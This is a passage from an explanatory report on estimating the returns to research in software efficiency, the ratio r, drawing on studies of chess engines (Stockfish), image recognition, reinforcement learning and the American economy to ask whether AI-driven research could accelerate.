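Erdil and colleagues counted authors with OpenAlex, a database that labels papers by topic. For computer vision they required two labels, "computer vision" and "deep learning", but for reinforcement learning they required only one. They say their results are sensitive to such choices and that they had too little data to choose in a more principled way.

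Staff numbers are a closer measure of the work behind today's leading systems. According to figures that Cunningham and colleagues collected, the total staff of the leading laboratories grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025. If a company hires salespeople faster than researchers, its total staff grows faster than its research, and an estimate of r based on total staff will be too low.

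Spending is a useful measure because it covers both people and equipment. To turn it into research input, Cunningham and colleagues subtract the growth in input prices from the growth in spending. This is the same as averaging the growth rates of researchers, experiment compute and the inference compute used for research, weighted by their shares of spending. If salaries are a third of the budget and staff grows by 0.9 log points a year, while computing is the other two thirds and grows by 1.2, research input grows by 1.1. But no standard price index suits AI research, where computing gets cheaper quickly and wages do not. There are also no public figures for the inference compute that laboratories use for research.

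In a large field, extra spending also drives up wages, and the next researcher hired may be less productive than the average one. Economists sometimes count patents instead, but a change in patent law can change the number of patents even when research stays the same.

Chess has an unusually detailed record of actual research activity because the developers of Stockfish test proposed changes on a shared platform, which records how many tests it completes each day. However, the number of tests depends on computers as well as people. On fixed hardware, twice as many AI researchers could not run twice as many tests unless each test needed less compute, so the returns to tests and the returns to researchers may differ.

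### Narrow and broad counts

All of these measures require deciding where the field ends. For chess, Erdil and colleagues see a case for counting only the people who work on the leading programs and a case for counting everyone who works on game-playing software. The choice can move r across the threshold. For example, suppose efficiency in a new specialty rises 16-fold in ten years, which is four doublings.

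| Who counts | At the start | Ten years later | Doublings | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists only | 100 | 3,200 | 5 | 0.8 |
| Specialists and a tenth of other AI researchers | 1,090 | 6,880 | 2.7 | 1.5 |
| All AI researchers | 10,000 | 40,000 | 2 | 2 |

The table assumes that cumulative research doubled as often as the head count. Counting only the specialists puts r below the threshold, while either of the wider counts puts it above, even though the software improved by the same amount in every case. A new specialty starts with few people, so its head count usually grows faster than the surrounding field's, which gives a lower r.

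The count of researchers affects r only through its growth rate. If a constant tenth of all AI researchers contribute to a specialty, counting all of them instead leaves r unchanged. Similarly, Chan and colleagues note that leaving out a neighbouring field does no harm if its workforce grows at the same rate.

The main reason to count researchers broadly is that ideas spill over from other fields. Modern language models, for example, rely on residual connections (shortcuts that carry information past a layer of the network), which became standard through work on image recognition. A count of language researchers leaves out the people who developed them. A count of laboratory staff likewise leaves out university researchers, whose numbers have probably grown more slowly, so including them would raise r. But a broad count also includes many people whose work never affected the software in question,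 and their numbers may grow at a different rate from those of the people whose work did.

Bloom and colleagues had this problem too. They explain, in a passage that Erdil and colleagues quote, that they looked into many more cases than they published and dropped those for which they could not match research input to output. One was the price of light, which fell because of electric generators, compact fluorescent bulbs and LEDs. They "simply did not know how to construct a research series" that covered them all. The published cases therefore favour technologies with a fairly self-contained research effort. AI software borrows from many fields, so its research input looks hard to measure, as it was for light.

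A head count also leaves out computing. If researchers had more computers for experiments every year, dividing progress by the growth in people alone credits the people with some of the progress that the computers made possible. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) shows that if extra researchers are a poor replacement for experiments, a fixed stock of computers limits total research input however many AI researchers there are. In that case, an r above 1 estimated from a head count would not be enough for hyperbolic growth.

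### A minimum check on the input

Any two quantities that grow steadily give an r, even if they are unrelated. For example, dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by that of the number of yoga teachers might give a value close to 1. Researchers should therefore rely on an input measure only if including it predicts progress better than leaving it out.

Leaving research input out of the Jones law means setting λ to 0. The term I^λ is then always 1, and the growth rate of efficiency depends only on the level efficiency has already reached. A researcher can fit the law to the earlier part of the record, once with λ = 0 and once with λ free to vary, and see which version better predicts the rest. If the measure of input is good, progress should be faster than expected when input is unusually high and slower when it is unusually low. When input and efficiency have both grown at nearly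 constant rates, this check can barely distinguish the two versions, because time predicts progress about as well as the head count does.

Erdil and colleagues call this a basic threshold for any serious input measure and report that often no available measure passes it. In their own data, the chess tests pass but the count of American researchers doesn't. Even passing doesn't prove that the research caused the progress, since progress in a field also tends to attract more researchers.

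The check needs more than one growth rate, and computer vision and reinforcement learning have only one each. The choice of head count in those fields is therefore a matter of judgement, but calculating r with both a narrow and a broad count at least shows how much r depends on that choice.

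## Choosing a method of estimation

After choosing measures of software efficiency and research input, a researcher must use them to estimate r. Erdil and colleagues compare four ways of doing this. The quickest needs only two growth rates, while the most accurate needs dozens of observations, which are available for very few kinds of software.

### Dividing the growth rates

The naive ratio is the average growth rate of efficiency, g_A, divided by the average growth rate of research input, g_I:

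r ≈ g_A / g_I

The ratio g_A/g_I equals r exactly if efficiency and research input both grow exponentially. A^(−β) then has to fall as fast as I^λ rises, so β·g_A = λ·g_I, and g_A/g_I equals λ/β, which is r.

The ratio is a misleading estimate of r when growth has not settled into this steady state. A team of constant size has a g_I of zero but still improves its software, so the ratio is infinite whatever the true r. The error can also be large when the team is growing. Suppose that β and λ are both 1, so the true r is 1, and research input grows by 0.1 log points a year. In the steady state, efficiency would also grow by 0.1 log points a year. The table shows the naive ratio for fields that start at, above or below that pace.

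| Growth of efficiency at the start | Naive ratio after 10 years | After 20 years | After 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 log points a year | 2.26 | 1.75 | 1.32 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.05 | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.86 |

A young field with many easy improvements left probably resembles the top row, where even fifty years of data give a ratio that is too high. For the chess program Stockfish, the naive ratio is 2.4, almost three times the r that Erdil and colleagues get from a full fit to the same data. They show that the ratio is more accurate when λ is large and research input keeps rising. The latest and largest research effort then outweighs all earlier research, so the starting point matters less.

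A researcher who is willing to assume a value for λ can do better with three dated values of efficiency, A₀, A₁ and A₂. If λ is 1, the Jones law implies

((A₂/A₀)^β − 1) / ((A₁/A₀)^β − 1) = R₂/R₁

where R₁ and R₂ are the total research done from the starting date to the second and third dates. The only unknown is β. In the top row of the table, efficiency rises from 1 to 9.6 after ten years and 32.9 after twenty, and R₂ is 3.72 times R₁. The equation then gives β = 1, and so the correct r.

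Both calculations assume that research affects progress immediately. Alston and Pardey (2022), in *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find?*, criticise dividing one year's productivity growth by the same year's researchers. Research adds to a stock of knowledge that raises productivity over many later years and gradually goes out of date. A constant delay doesn't bias the estimate if research has always grown at the same rate. But if hiring has recently sped up, today's progress comes partly from the slower-growing workforce of a few years ago, and dividing by today's growth in staff underestimates r.

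### Fitting a straight line

Estimating λ as well as β takes more data. Solving the Jones law between two dates gives

A₂^β − A₁^β = β · θ · (the total of I^λ between the dates)

Each pair of successive dates gives one such equation. The law has three unknowns, θ, β and λ, so a researcher needs at least three pairs, or four dated values of A. If chance also affects progress, the size of the random variation is a fourth unknown and requires a fifth value. Even with five values, there would be no data left to check whether the law fits.

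Log-linear regression is the simplest method that estimates both exponents. Taking logarithms of the Jones law turns it into a sum:

log(growth rate of A) = log θ − β · log A + λ · log I + error

Each observation consists of the growth rate and average research input over a short interval, and the efficiency at the start of that interval. Ordinary regression software then finds the β and λ that minimize the errors.

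The method fails if efficiency stands still or falls, because its growth rate is then zero or negative and has no real logarithm. American productivity fell between 1976 and 1983, for example, so Erdil and colleagues could not use regression there. Longer intervals can hide such falls, but research input may then change too much within an interval for its average to be a good summary. Where the data allow it, Erdil and colleagues recommend regression as a first pass and as a check on more complicated methods, which are easier to get wrong.

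### Allowing for luck

Maximum likelihood uses a version of the Jones law that includes randomness, which allows efficiency to fall in some periods. It chooses the exponents that make the whole observed series most probable. With plenty of data and a correct description of the randomness, it is the most accurate of the four methods. If that description is wrong, the estimated exponents can be wrong however long the series is.

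The simplest model of efficiency growth is a steady drift with many small random movements around it. Suppose a program's efficiency usually rises by about 3% a month, but doubles in one month when its developers adopt a new technique. Small random movements would almost never add up to a doubling in a month, so fitting this model would either exaggerate the random variation in every other month or shift the exponents so that research input seems to explain the leap. A model that allows sudden jumps can treat the doubling as a rare event and estimate the exponents mainly from the other months. Erdil and colleagues allowed jumps for Stockfish, whose efficiency leapt in 2020, but used the smoother model for American productivity.

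Anyone fitting the model also has to decide whether researchers working at the same time share the same luck. If λ is 1 and each researcher's luck is independent, a team four times as large has random swings about twice as large, because good and bad luck partly cancel. If they all depend on the same approach, the swings are four times as large. The choice affects how much weight the fit gives to periods with a lot of research, and Erdil and colleagues report that it substantially changes their estimates of λ, β and r. Theory gives little guidance on which form is right, so it has to be inferred from the data, which uses up still more data.

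### Starting from a prior

Bayesian estimation uses the same stochastic law but adds a prior over all the unknowns. The posterior probability of each combination of values is proportional to its prior probability times the probability of the observed data given those values. In practice, a computer draws thousands of samples from the posterior instead of calculating it in full.

Bayesian estimation works even with fewer observations than unknowns, which is why Erdil and colleagues used it for computer vision and reinforcement learning. Unlike the naive ratio, it also gives an uncertainty range. As data accumulate, the prior matters less and the result approaches the maximum likelihood estimate.

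With little data, however, the prior can affect the answer in ways that are hard to see. Erdil and colleagues had to choose a typical pace of progress even for their deliberately vague prior. They found that when the observed pace was much slower, the calculation tended to attribute this partly to diminishing returns, which lowers the estimate of r. They also warn against basing a prior on knowledge of the data, because someone who chooses a prior to match a field's known rapid progress counts the same evidence twice.

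### When research and progress rise together

Even a long series can give poor estimates of λ and β. If research input and efficiency both grow steadily, their effects are hard to separate, a problem called collinearity.

Bloom and colleagues, for example, compiled yearly figures for American total factor productivity (output per unit of labour and capital combined) from 1948 to 2014. They measured research as spending on intellectual property divided by the wages of highly educated workers. Productivity grew by 1.41% a year and research by 5.15%. A β of 3.65 with a λ of 1 fits this steady growth, in which case ideas get much harder to find and extra researchers make up for it. A β of 1.83 with a λ of 0.5 fits equally well. A β and a λ of 0 also fit equally well, in which case ideas get no harder to find and research has no effect on growth. Only the years in which research or productivity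 departed from its trend can help to choose between these explanations.

The correlation between the two series is 0.974, where 1 would mean they moved together perfectly. As a rule of thumb, a correlation of ρ multiplies the effective number of observations for separating the exponents λ and β by 1 − ρ². Here that reduces 67 yearly observations to between three and four. Economists would need about 1,300 years of data like these to separate the exponents as precisely as they could with 67 yearly observations of uncorrelated series.

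Collinearity does much less damage to the ratio of the exponents, and three methods give similar values of r.

| Method | β | λ | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in growth per researcher (Bloom and colleagues) | 3.1 | 1, by assumption | 0.32 |
| Naive ratio | – | – | 0.27 |
| Maximum likelihood (Erdil and colleagues) | 5.42 (standard error 2.5) | 1.33 (standard error 0.8) | 0.245 |

Bloom and colleagues assumed that λ is 1 and compared the fall in growth per researcher with the rise in productivity over the same period. Erdil and colleagues advise against this shortcut because it relies on an approximation that can fail, though they put the error at only a few per cent in this case.

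The agreement in the last column is less reassuring than it looks, because almost all of the precision in Erdil and colleagues' estimate of r comes from assuming that research has a positive effect. They repeated their fit 100 times with a bootstrap, a technique that imitates collecting new data. In six of the runs λ was negative, which would mean that more research slows progress. With those runs included, the standard error of r was 17.4, so the estimate was useless. Without them, the median estimate was 0.251 and the standard error was 0.056.

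The data provide only weak support for that assumption. Erdil and colleagues compared the full model with one in which λ is 0 and found a p-value of 0.13. This means that if research had no effect, the full model would still look at least this much better about 13% of the time by chance, compared with the usual cut-off of 5%. There may be good reasons beyond these data to believe that research raises productivity, but then the narrow range for r depends on those reasons as well as on the 67 years of data, and the standard error of r does not reflect this.

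Researchers can get around collinearity by taking λ from other studies and estimating only β. A 2020 review by Sequeira and Neves, which Erdil and colleagues cite, found fairly strong diminishing returns to adding research effort at any one time, so λ is probably well below 1. But that evidence comes from human researchers in the wider economy and may not apply to AI research.

In AI research, the effects of new ideas are also hard to separate from those of greater scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* cites an estimate that the computing used to train notable models grew about fourfold a year. A study that measures efficiency gains over time can therefore attribute gains from greater scale to new ideas.

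### What the American figures measure

The weak link between research and productivity could also mean that one of the two series measures the wrong thing. *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* (Guzey, Rischel and colleagues, 2021) argues that both do.

Guzey and colleagues test the measure of research on Moore's law, for which Bloom and colleagues' headline figure is an 18-fold rise in researchers. Counting only research on semiconductors reduces the rise to 8-fold, as Bloom and colleagues report. If half of that research now goes into other products, such as solar cells and sensors, the rise is 4-fold. If the most talented engineers have also moved into software, and the average semiconductor researcher produces a quarter as many ideas as before, effective research has not risen. Guzey and colleagues add another factor of two for older, more bureaucratic companies,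 which would mean that effective research has halved.

Each of these corrections raises r. The naive ratio for Moore's law rises from nearly 5 to 6.7 if research grew 8-fold, and to 10 if it grew 4-fold. If research did not grow, the ratio has no finite value.

The last three steps are assumptions, and even Guzey and colleagues find it implausible that the number of researchers needed stayed constant. In their reply, Bloom and colleagues question whether anyone believes that the effective number of researchers working on Moore's law was the same in 1975 and 2005. They also argue in their paper that dividing spending by wages already allows for talent, since less able researchers earn less. Guzey and colleagues answer that pay varies less than ability does. The exercise makes it much less certain how much the research needed for Moore's law increased, but it doesn't overturn the finding that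 it did increase. For AI, the correction for talent might go the other way. If the field has attracted unusually able people, a head count understates the growth of research and makes the estimate of r too high.

Their objection to productivity as a measure of progress is harder to answer, because productivity can fall while technology improves. Between 1973 and 1982, American total factor productivity fell by about 2%, while the number of transistors on a chip rose from 3,500 to 134,000, crop yields rose by 16%, and life expectancy rose by 2.6 years. Productivity also depends on recessions, regulation and how well an economy uses its workers and machines.

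In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) examine the step from research to ideas separately from the step from ideas to growth. They matched patents to the records of all American companies with employees. Patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of research rose between 1977 and 2017. The increase in a company's patents associated with a 1% increase in its research spending also rose, from 0.26% to 0.48%. The link between faster growth in a company's patents and faster growth in its sales per worker did not weaken. Instead, the growth that patents did not account for declined.

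If patents are a fair count of new ideas and λ is 1, this result contradicts the usual estimates of β. In the Jones law, the number of new ideas per researcher can rise over time only if β is below 1, which would put r above 1 instead of near 0.3. But many ideas never become patents, and companies may patent smaller ideas than they used to. Fort and colleagues tried to allow for this by also counting citations and breakthrough patents, and both rose relative to research spending. At the least, the American r of about 0.3 is a poor guide to how quickly ideas run out in a single technology. Software efficiency avoids part of this problem, because it doesn't depend on recessions or on how well the rest of the economy works.

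### When progress attracts research

All four methods treat research input as the cause and progress as the effect. But a breakthrough can also attract researchers, companies and money to a field. Economists call this endogeneity, meaning that the supposed cause partly depends on the effect, or on something else that influences both.

If a new technique speeds up a field and also attracts many people to it, a regression's estimates of λ and r will be too high, because they will include progress that would have happened without the newcomers. The estimate of λ can also be too low, for example if a company hires more researchers whenever its progress stalls, so that large teams coincide with slow progress. A feedback loop depends on how much faster software would improve if someone added researchers for a reason unrelated to the pace of progress, such as the arrival of AI systems that can do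 the work.

The standard remedy is an instrument, something that affects progress only by changing research input. A visa lottery that gave some laboratories more researchers than others might qualify. Comparing the lucky laboratories with the unlucky ones would show the effect of the extra researchers. Erdil and colleagues looked for an instrument for Stockfish but did not find a convincing one with enough data. Instruments also usually make estimates noisier, which is a serious problem when data are already scarce.

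Endogeneity can also distort the measure of efficiency. Whitfill's *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (2025) examines a 2024 study by Ho and others that inferred efficiency gains from the published results of language models. Laboratories test their methods in small experiments before choosing how much computing and data to use. If those with better methods also train on more data, the analysis attributes some of the methods' benefit to the data and underestimates software progress. It overestimates software progress if they use less data because they are already ahead.

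Whitfill simulated both cases with a true improvement of 45% a year. The estimated improvement was 16.5% a year when the correlation between the amount of data and the unobserved quality of the methods was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. With the same growth in research input, a true r of 1 would be estimated as about 0.4 in the first case and 2.1 in the second. Whitfill warns that the exact figures depend on how much the quality of methods varies between laboratories.

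Some evidence suggests that the actual bias is upward. In experiments that hold the methods fixed, extra data improve a language model much more than they appear to in the 2024 study. If bias explained the whole difference, the study would overstate the rate of software progress about ninefold, but Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument because the results could differ for many other reasons. Experiments that assign computing or methods at random would avoid the problem, because the amount of computing would not depend on how good the methods were.

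## Computer chess: the estimate with the best data

Stockfish is a free, open-source chess program, or engine, that plays far better than any human. It is useful for estimating r mainly because of its records. Volunteers write the code in public. Before they accept a change, they test it on a platform called Fishtest, which plays the changed program against the current one on computers lent by other volunteers. Fishtest logs how many tests it completes each day, which provides a daily measure of research input. The project also plays long matches between versions to measure how much stronger the program has become. From these matches, Erdil and colleagues took 255 dated values of software efficiency, starting in 2013.

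Progress in chess is also a saving in running the program, so the threshold of r = 1 applies without the correction φ.

### From rating points to efficiency

Chess players' strength is usually given as an Elo rating. Only differences between ratings are meaningful. A player rated 100 points above an opponent can expect to score about 64%, counting a draw as half a win, and one rated 200 points above can expect 76%.

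To convert rating points into efficiency, we need to know how many points a faster computer would have added. A chess engine looks ahead at possible moves and judges the positions they lead to, and the work multiplies with every move it looks ahead. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) gives the example of a game with ten possible moves at each turn, where looking four turns ahead means judging 10,000 positions and looking six turns ahead means judging a million. Multiplying the computing power by a fixed factor therefore lets the engine look ahead by a roughly fixed number of extra turns, and over a limited range it adds a roughly fixed number of rating points.

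Stockfish's *Useful data*, a page of measurements that the project publishes, puts the gain from a 1% speed-up at 1.43 points in long games, where each side has 60 seconds plus 0.6 seconds per move. Erdil and colleagues extend this to gains of any size:

efficiency gain = exp(ΔElo / 142.987)

If a new version is 50 points stronger, its efficiency gain is exp(50/142.987), or 1.42, which is equivalent to running the old version on a computer that is 42% faster. Another 50 points would bring the total gain to a factor of 2.01, so efficiency doubles about every 99 points.

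### The fit

Erdil and colleagues used maximum likelihood to fit a version of the Jones law that allows sudden upward jumps. They estimated β = 0.476 (standard error 0.066) and λ = 0.392 (standard error 0.079). The ratio λ/β gives r = 0.825 (standard error 0.15).

Unlike the figures for the American economy, these data contain some evidence that research input affects progress. If the number of tests had no effect, evidence at least this strong would appear only about four times in a thousand (p = 0.004, compared with 0.13 for the American economy). Fishtest's activity has gone up and down instead of rising in step with efficiency, which makes it much easier to separate λ from β.

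The test counts also pass the basic check on an input measure. Erdil and colleagues fitted the law to the first 80% of the observations and used it to predict the rest. Letting λ vary instead of fixing it at 0 raised the log probability of the later observations by 2.79 nats, making them about 16 times as probable. Spread over some 50 observations, the advantage is only about 6% each, and Erdil and colleagues think that a different model or additional controls could overturn the result.

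They chose the 80% cut-off so that the earlier part would include the largest event in the series. In August 2020, Stockfish's developers added a small neural network to judge positions, which hand-written rules had done until then, and efficiency leapt. Without such a leap in the earlier data, both versions of the model would have treated leaps as nearly impossible, and the comparison would have depended on which version happened to give this one a higher probability. Even the full model rarely produces a leap of that size in simulations. This casts considerable doubt on the model's description of luck, on which the standard errors depend.

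The estimate of r is about 1.2 standard errors below 1. Two standard errors on either side give a range of roughly 0.53 to 1.13, so the data favour fading growth but don't exclude acceleration. If the uncertainty followed a bell curve around the estimate, the probability that r is above 1 would be about 12%. This probability doesn't account for possible errors in the Jones law, the test counts or the conversion from rating points.

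### Why the naive ratio is almost three times too high

Over the same period, the number of tests grew by 23% a year and efficiency by 55%. Dividing the growth in efficiency by the growth in tests gives a naive ratio of about 2.4.

With r = 0.825, growth of 0.23 log points a year in testing can sustain efficiency growth of only about 0.19 log points a year. Stockfish improved almost three times as fast because it had not yet reached that steady rate. With a β of 0.476, the fast growth from early, easy improvements takes many doublings to fade. On a smooth path with the fitted exponents, growth that averaged 0.55 log points a year over ten years would have started at about 1.6 and slowed to 0.3. Using the naive ratio means averaging over that whole decline and attributing all of the improvement to the growth in testing.

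The 2020 jump explains little of the error. The Computer Chess Index (2026), a rating list, rates the first version with the neural network 105 points above its predecessor in long games. By the formula, that is about one of the almost eight doublings in ten years. Leaving it out would lower the naive ratio only to about 2.1. Anyone with only the two growth rates would have placed chess far above the threshold and could not have noticed the mistake.

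### What a rating point is worth

The formula extrapolates from a rule for small speed-ups. Stockfish's page recommends the rule for speed-ups below about 5%, and the measurements behind it go no higher than 16%, but Erdil and colleagues apply it to efficiency gains of many doublings.

The same page reports a direct check, in which the project played version 17 (2024) against version 14 (2021) and gave the older program increasing amounts of time until the two were equally strong. The table compares the result with the small-speed-up rule, which is 2.10 points per 1% speed-up for fast games (10 seconds plus 0.1 seconds per move). "Unbalanced" openings start from positions that favour one side, which reduces draws.

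| Games | Openings | Version 17's lead with equal time | Efficiency gain by the rule | Time version 14 needs to draw level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | Unbalanced | 165 points | 2.2-fold | about 6-fold |
| Fast | Ordinary | 108 points | 1.7-fold | about 6-fold |
| Long | Unbalanced | 164 points | 3.1-fold | about 16-fold |
| Long | Ordinary | 72 points | 1.6-fold | about 16-fold |

The 16-fold figure is an extrapolation, since the project stopped at eight times as much time, with version 14 still behind. But even a factor of eight is well above what the rule predicts. The choice of openings strongly affects the rating lead but hardly changes the time needed to draw level.

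The rule falls short because extra time helps less and less. In the long games with unbalanced openings, version 14 gained an average of 39 points per doubling of its time, compared with 99 under the formula. In an older match on Stockfish's page, eight times as much time added 218 points, or 73 per doubling.

This has a large effect on r. The fit determines how quickly rating gains shrink as the rating rises, and the conversion turns rating points into doublings of efficiency. If a doubling is worth half as many points, the same rating gain contains twice as many doublings, which halves β, leaves λ unchanged and doubles r. The central estimate of r exceeds 1 if a doubling is worth less than about 82 points. At 73 points r would be 1.13, and at 39 points it would be about 2.1.

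The last figure is almost certainly too high for the whole series because it comes from recent, very strong versions and one set of openings. Correcting it properly would require matches of this kind between versions from every period. It is also unclear how much the value of extra time has changed. In one set of very fast games with unbalanced openings, a 20% difference in time was worth 38 points to version 7 and 25 to version 15. A later edition of Stockfish's *Useful data* includes another test, covering versions 5 to 17.1, in which the same difference was worth 28 to 39 points, with only a slight downward trend.

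Matches between versions of the same engine tend to exaggerate rating gains, which could instead make r too high. But the rule for speed-ups also comes from Stockfish playing against itself, so the two exaggerations should partly cancel. On balance, the conversion probably makes r too low. It also adds uncertainty at least as large as the published standard error, which doesn't include it.

Newer versions have the same problem. The Stockfish release notes for version 18, from January 2026, report a gain of up to 46 points over version 17, and those for version 19 report up to 44 more. By the formula, 46 points is a 38% gain in efficiency. The Computer Chess Index puts version 18 only 10 points above version 17 in long games, which would be a 7% gain. No published estimate of r appears to use these versions. Adding their ratings to the old series could make progress appear to slow sharply,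 but part of that slowdown would come from the shrinking value of a rating point.

### Better software or bigger computers

Some of Stockfish's progress may consist of adapting to faster machines. To measure how much, the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed two matches in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021). In the first, an old engine runs on the computers of its day, and the experimenter measures how little computing a new engine needs to beat it. In the second, the new engine runs on modern computers, and the experimenter measures how much computing the old engine would need to beat it. The first match measures improvement at the task the old engine's developers were working on. The second also includes whatever makes the new engine better suited to large amounts of computing.

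The matches between versions 14 and 17 come close to this design on a small scale. Version 17 with 10 seconds plays about as well as version 14 with 60 seconds, a saving of about sixfold at the older program's level. Version 14 needs about 16 times as long to match version 17 with 60 seconds. Both figures describe the same three years of work, and at a constant rate they correspond to 0.56 and 0.87 log points a year.

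For a feedback loop on fixed hardware, the sixfold figure is the more cautious choice. It measures how many more copies of a program with the old ability could run on the same computers. The larger figure also counts the value of better play, which the same computers could deliver only by running fewer copies.

Newer software also helps more in deeper searches. According to Stockfish's page, version 10 had to examine about seven times as many positions as version 17 to look 20 levels ahead, 21 times as many for 30 levels, and 338 times as many for 49. These ratios overstate the gain in playing strength, because newer versions skip more unpromising moves, which makes their search to a given depth less thorough.

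Over longer periods, the evidence comes from running modern engines on simulated old computers. In *Measuring hardware overhang*, Hippke (2020) limited how many positions Stockfish 8 could examine, matched each limit to the speed of a historical processor, and had the engine play some 10,000 matches against slower copies of itself and older engines. Stockfish 8 reached a rating of 2,850, the level of the world champion Garry Kasparov, on the equivalent of an ordinary desktop computer from 1994. The first computer to beat Kasparov in a match, in 1997, was IBM's Deep Blue, a supercomputer with 480 special-purpose chess chips.

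Hippke concludes that better software was worth at most a 100- to 1,000-fold increase in computing, or slightly more than ten years of hardware progress. The gain was smaller on even slower machines, which can do little with any program. Software written for modern machines also doesn't always run well on old ones. Leela Chess Zero, which is built around a larger neural network, needed about twice as much computing as Stockfish 8 to reach 3,000 points on a 1990s processor.

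This is good evidence that most of the improvement in classical engines was more than adaptation. It is weaker evidence about research on fixed hardware, because the people who wrote Stockfish 8 could play thousands of test games on modern computers. Nobody knows how many of their ideas they would have found using 1994 computers.

Thompson and colleagues seem to give software much less credit. They collected chess programs from 1957 to 2019 and found that a tenfold increase in computing was associated with a rating 242 points higher. Differences in computing accounted for 88% of the variation in strength, leaving 12% for everything else. In the comments on Christiano's post, by contrast, Hippke guessed that about 70% of the improvement in recent decades came from software and 30% from computing.

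The two figures conflict less than they appear to. Programs that used more computing power were also newer and had better software, so a comparison based on computing power alone attributes much of the software's contribution to computing power. Hippke's guess relies on ratings from matches between versions of Stockfish, and those ratings probably exaggerate progress. Matches that vary computing power and software separately are more informative than either figure.

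### From chess tests to AI research

The fit measures the returns to tests, which may differ from the returns to researchers. Fishtest doesn't record how long anyone thought about an idea before submitting it. If ideas are plentiful and testing is the slow step, extra researchers would contribute less than an r of 0.825 implies unless they also had more computers. If good ideas are scarce, better researchers could make more progress with the same number of tests, and r would understate what they could achieve.

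Counting tests also leaves out how much computing each one takes. A change worth one rating point is hard to tell from luck, and detecting an improvement half as large takes about four times as many games. According to Stockfish's page, a change has to be worth a speed-up of about 0.7%, or one point, to have an even chance of passing the test in long games. If tests became longer as the remaining improvements became smaller, computing for tests grew faster than the number of tests, and the returns to that computing would be lower than 0.825.

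On fixed hardware, a more efficient engine could partly offset this by playing test games of the same quality in less time. Whether the number of useful tests would keep pace with efficiency depends on which effect is stronger. The same question applies to experiment compute in AI research.

Some of the work behind Stockfish never went through Fishtest. The neural network of 2020 drew on methods from shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, Yu Nasu suggested three more techniques from shogi that month and thought they could add 100 to 200 points, which by the formula is one or two doublings. The networks also need training data, which according to the release notes for version 18 included more than 100 billion positions evaluated by Leela Chess Zero, a separate project with its own developers and computers.

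Training in advance reduces the computing needed during play. The conversion counts this saving as a gain in efficiency, but the test count leaves out the computing used for training. Christiano wanted to exclude knowledge gained this way from the proposed matches because including it could greatly overstate the returns to human research. If the uncounted computing grew faster than the number of tests, as seems likely after 2020, the estimate of r is too high.

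According to the Chessprogramming wiki, the number of ideas and code changes rose significantly after the developers merged the neural network. They may have put in this extra effort because the new kind of evaluation offered many easy improvements. If so, this endogeneity makes the fitted λ and r too high.

Chess also may not resemble AI research. One commenter on Christiano's post objected that chess engines had improved through a slow accumulation of chess-specific tricks, and that the field's long, steady record was a sign that chess was an unusual problem. In other fields, a single paper has cut the computing needed by many factors of ten. Another commenter doubted that the experiment could help forecast the impact of AI unless it dealt with neural networks. Christiano agreed that improving neural networks differs from improving a chess search, but thought the two were related. Finding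 that doubling research doubles performance in several kinds of software would make the same result more likely for neural networks. Stockfish now contains a neural network, although it is tiny by the standards of modern AI.

Epoch AI gives chess more weight than the other four kinds of software because the chess data are the best, and calls the result weak evidence against runaway growth, provided that AI research resembles work on chess engines. The evidence is indeed weak, because the uncounted training, the borrowed methods and the rush of effort after 2020 suggest that the true r is lower than 0.825, while the direct matches between versions suggest that it is higher. The conversion alone is enough to move the central estimate across the threshold. The project could settle that part of the dispute fairly easily by playing more of its old versions against new ones with unequal time.

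## Computer vision and reinforcement learning: estimates from a single growth rate

Erdil and colleagues had 255 dated values of software efficiency for chess, but only one average growth rate each for computer vision and reinforcement learning, which are much closer to modern AI. Efficiency doubled every nine months in vision between 2012 and 2022, and every 11 months in reinforcement learning between 2015 and 2019. Their central estimates of r are 1.44 for vision and 1.58 for reinforcement learning. Both are well above the threshold, but they depend heavily on how other researchers measured the two growth rates and on assumptions about the years between the start and end of each period.

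### Fitting a curve to image-recognition results

The vision figure comes from Erdil and Besiroglu, who used 124 programs tested on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs. They took at most three programs from each paper and left out later re-implementations. Most papers did not report training compute, so Erdil and Besiroglu estimated it. They either multiplied the number of operations in the network by the number of training passes, or multiplied the training time by the chips' speed, often assuming the chips ran at 30% of their top speed.

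The study's equation treats a program's accuracy as the product of two S-shaped curves. One rises with training compute and the other with the number of training pictures, so a shortage of either limits accuracy. The year of publication shifts both curves, so the fit can separate software that makes better use of compute from software that makes better use of pictures. The nine-month doubling measures the first kind of progress. The second is estimated at 38% a year, with a 95% range from −47% to 134%, so it is unclear whether programs became any better at learning from a limited number of pictures.

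The fit was fragile because several quite different sets of values matched the data almost equally well. When Erdil and Besiroglu repeated the fit on resampled data, up to 5% of the runs produced a different solution from the main one.

They also divided the gains in accuracy among software, compute and data. Software accounts for 65% of the improvement from AlexNet to ResNet-50, but only 31% of the improvement from ResNet-50 to BiT-L, a later and much larger network. The equation holds the pace of software progress constant, so the falling share mainly reflects the rapid growth of compute and data and isn't evidence that the field is running short of ideas.

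### Learning Atari games from fewer frames

*Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency* (Dorner, 2021) measures progress by how much practice a program needs to reach a given score. The main test is a set of 57 Atari video games, with practice counted as the number of frames of each game used in training. The target is the typical score of DQN, a 2015 program that learned to play from the pixels on the screen. Dorner used published training curves to find how many frames each later program needed to match that score.

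Each publication adds a data point for the best result up to that date, even if it did not improve on it, so periods without progress lengthen the estimated doubling time. An exponential curve fitted to these points gives the 11-month doubling time that Erdil and colleagues used. Dorner also tried the scores of three stronger programs as targets. The last column below shows the naive ratio in each case, assuming the number of researchers grew at the rate Erdil and colleagues found.

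| Program whose score is the target | Doubling time | Naive ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Double DQN | 10 months | 1.8 |
| DQN | 11 months | 1.7 |
| Dueling DQN | 15 months | 1.2 |
| C51 | 18 months | 1.0 |

The choice of target alone can therefore move the estimate from well above the threshold to almost exactly on it. The C51 figure is the least reliable, because the record for that target changed only once in three years.

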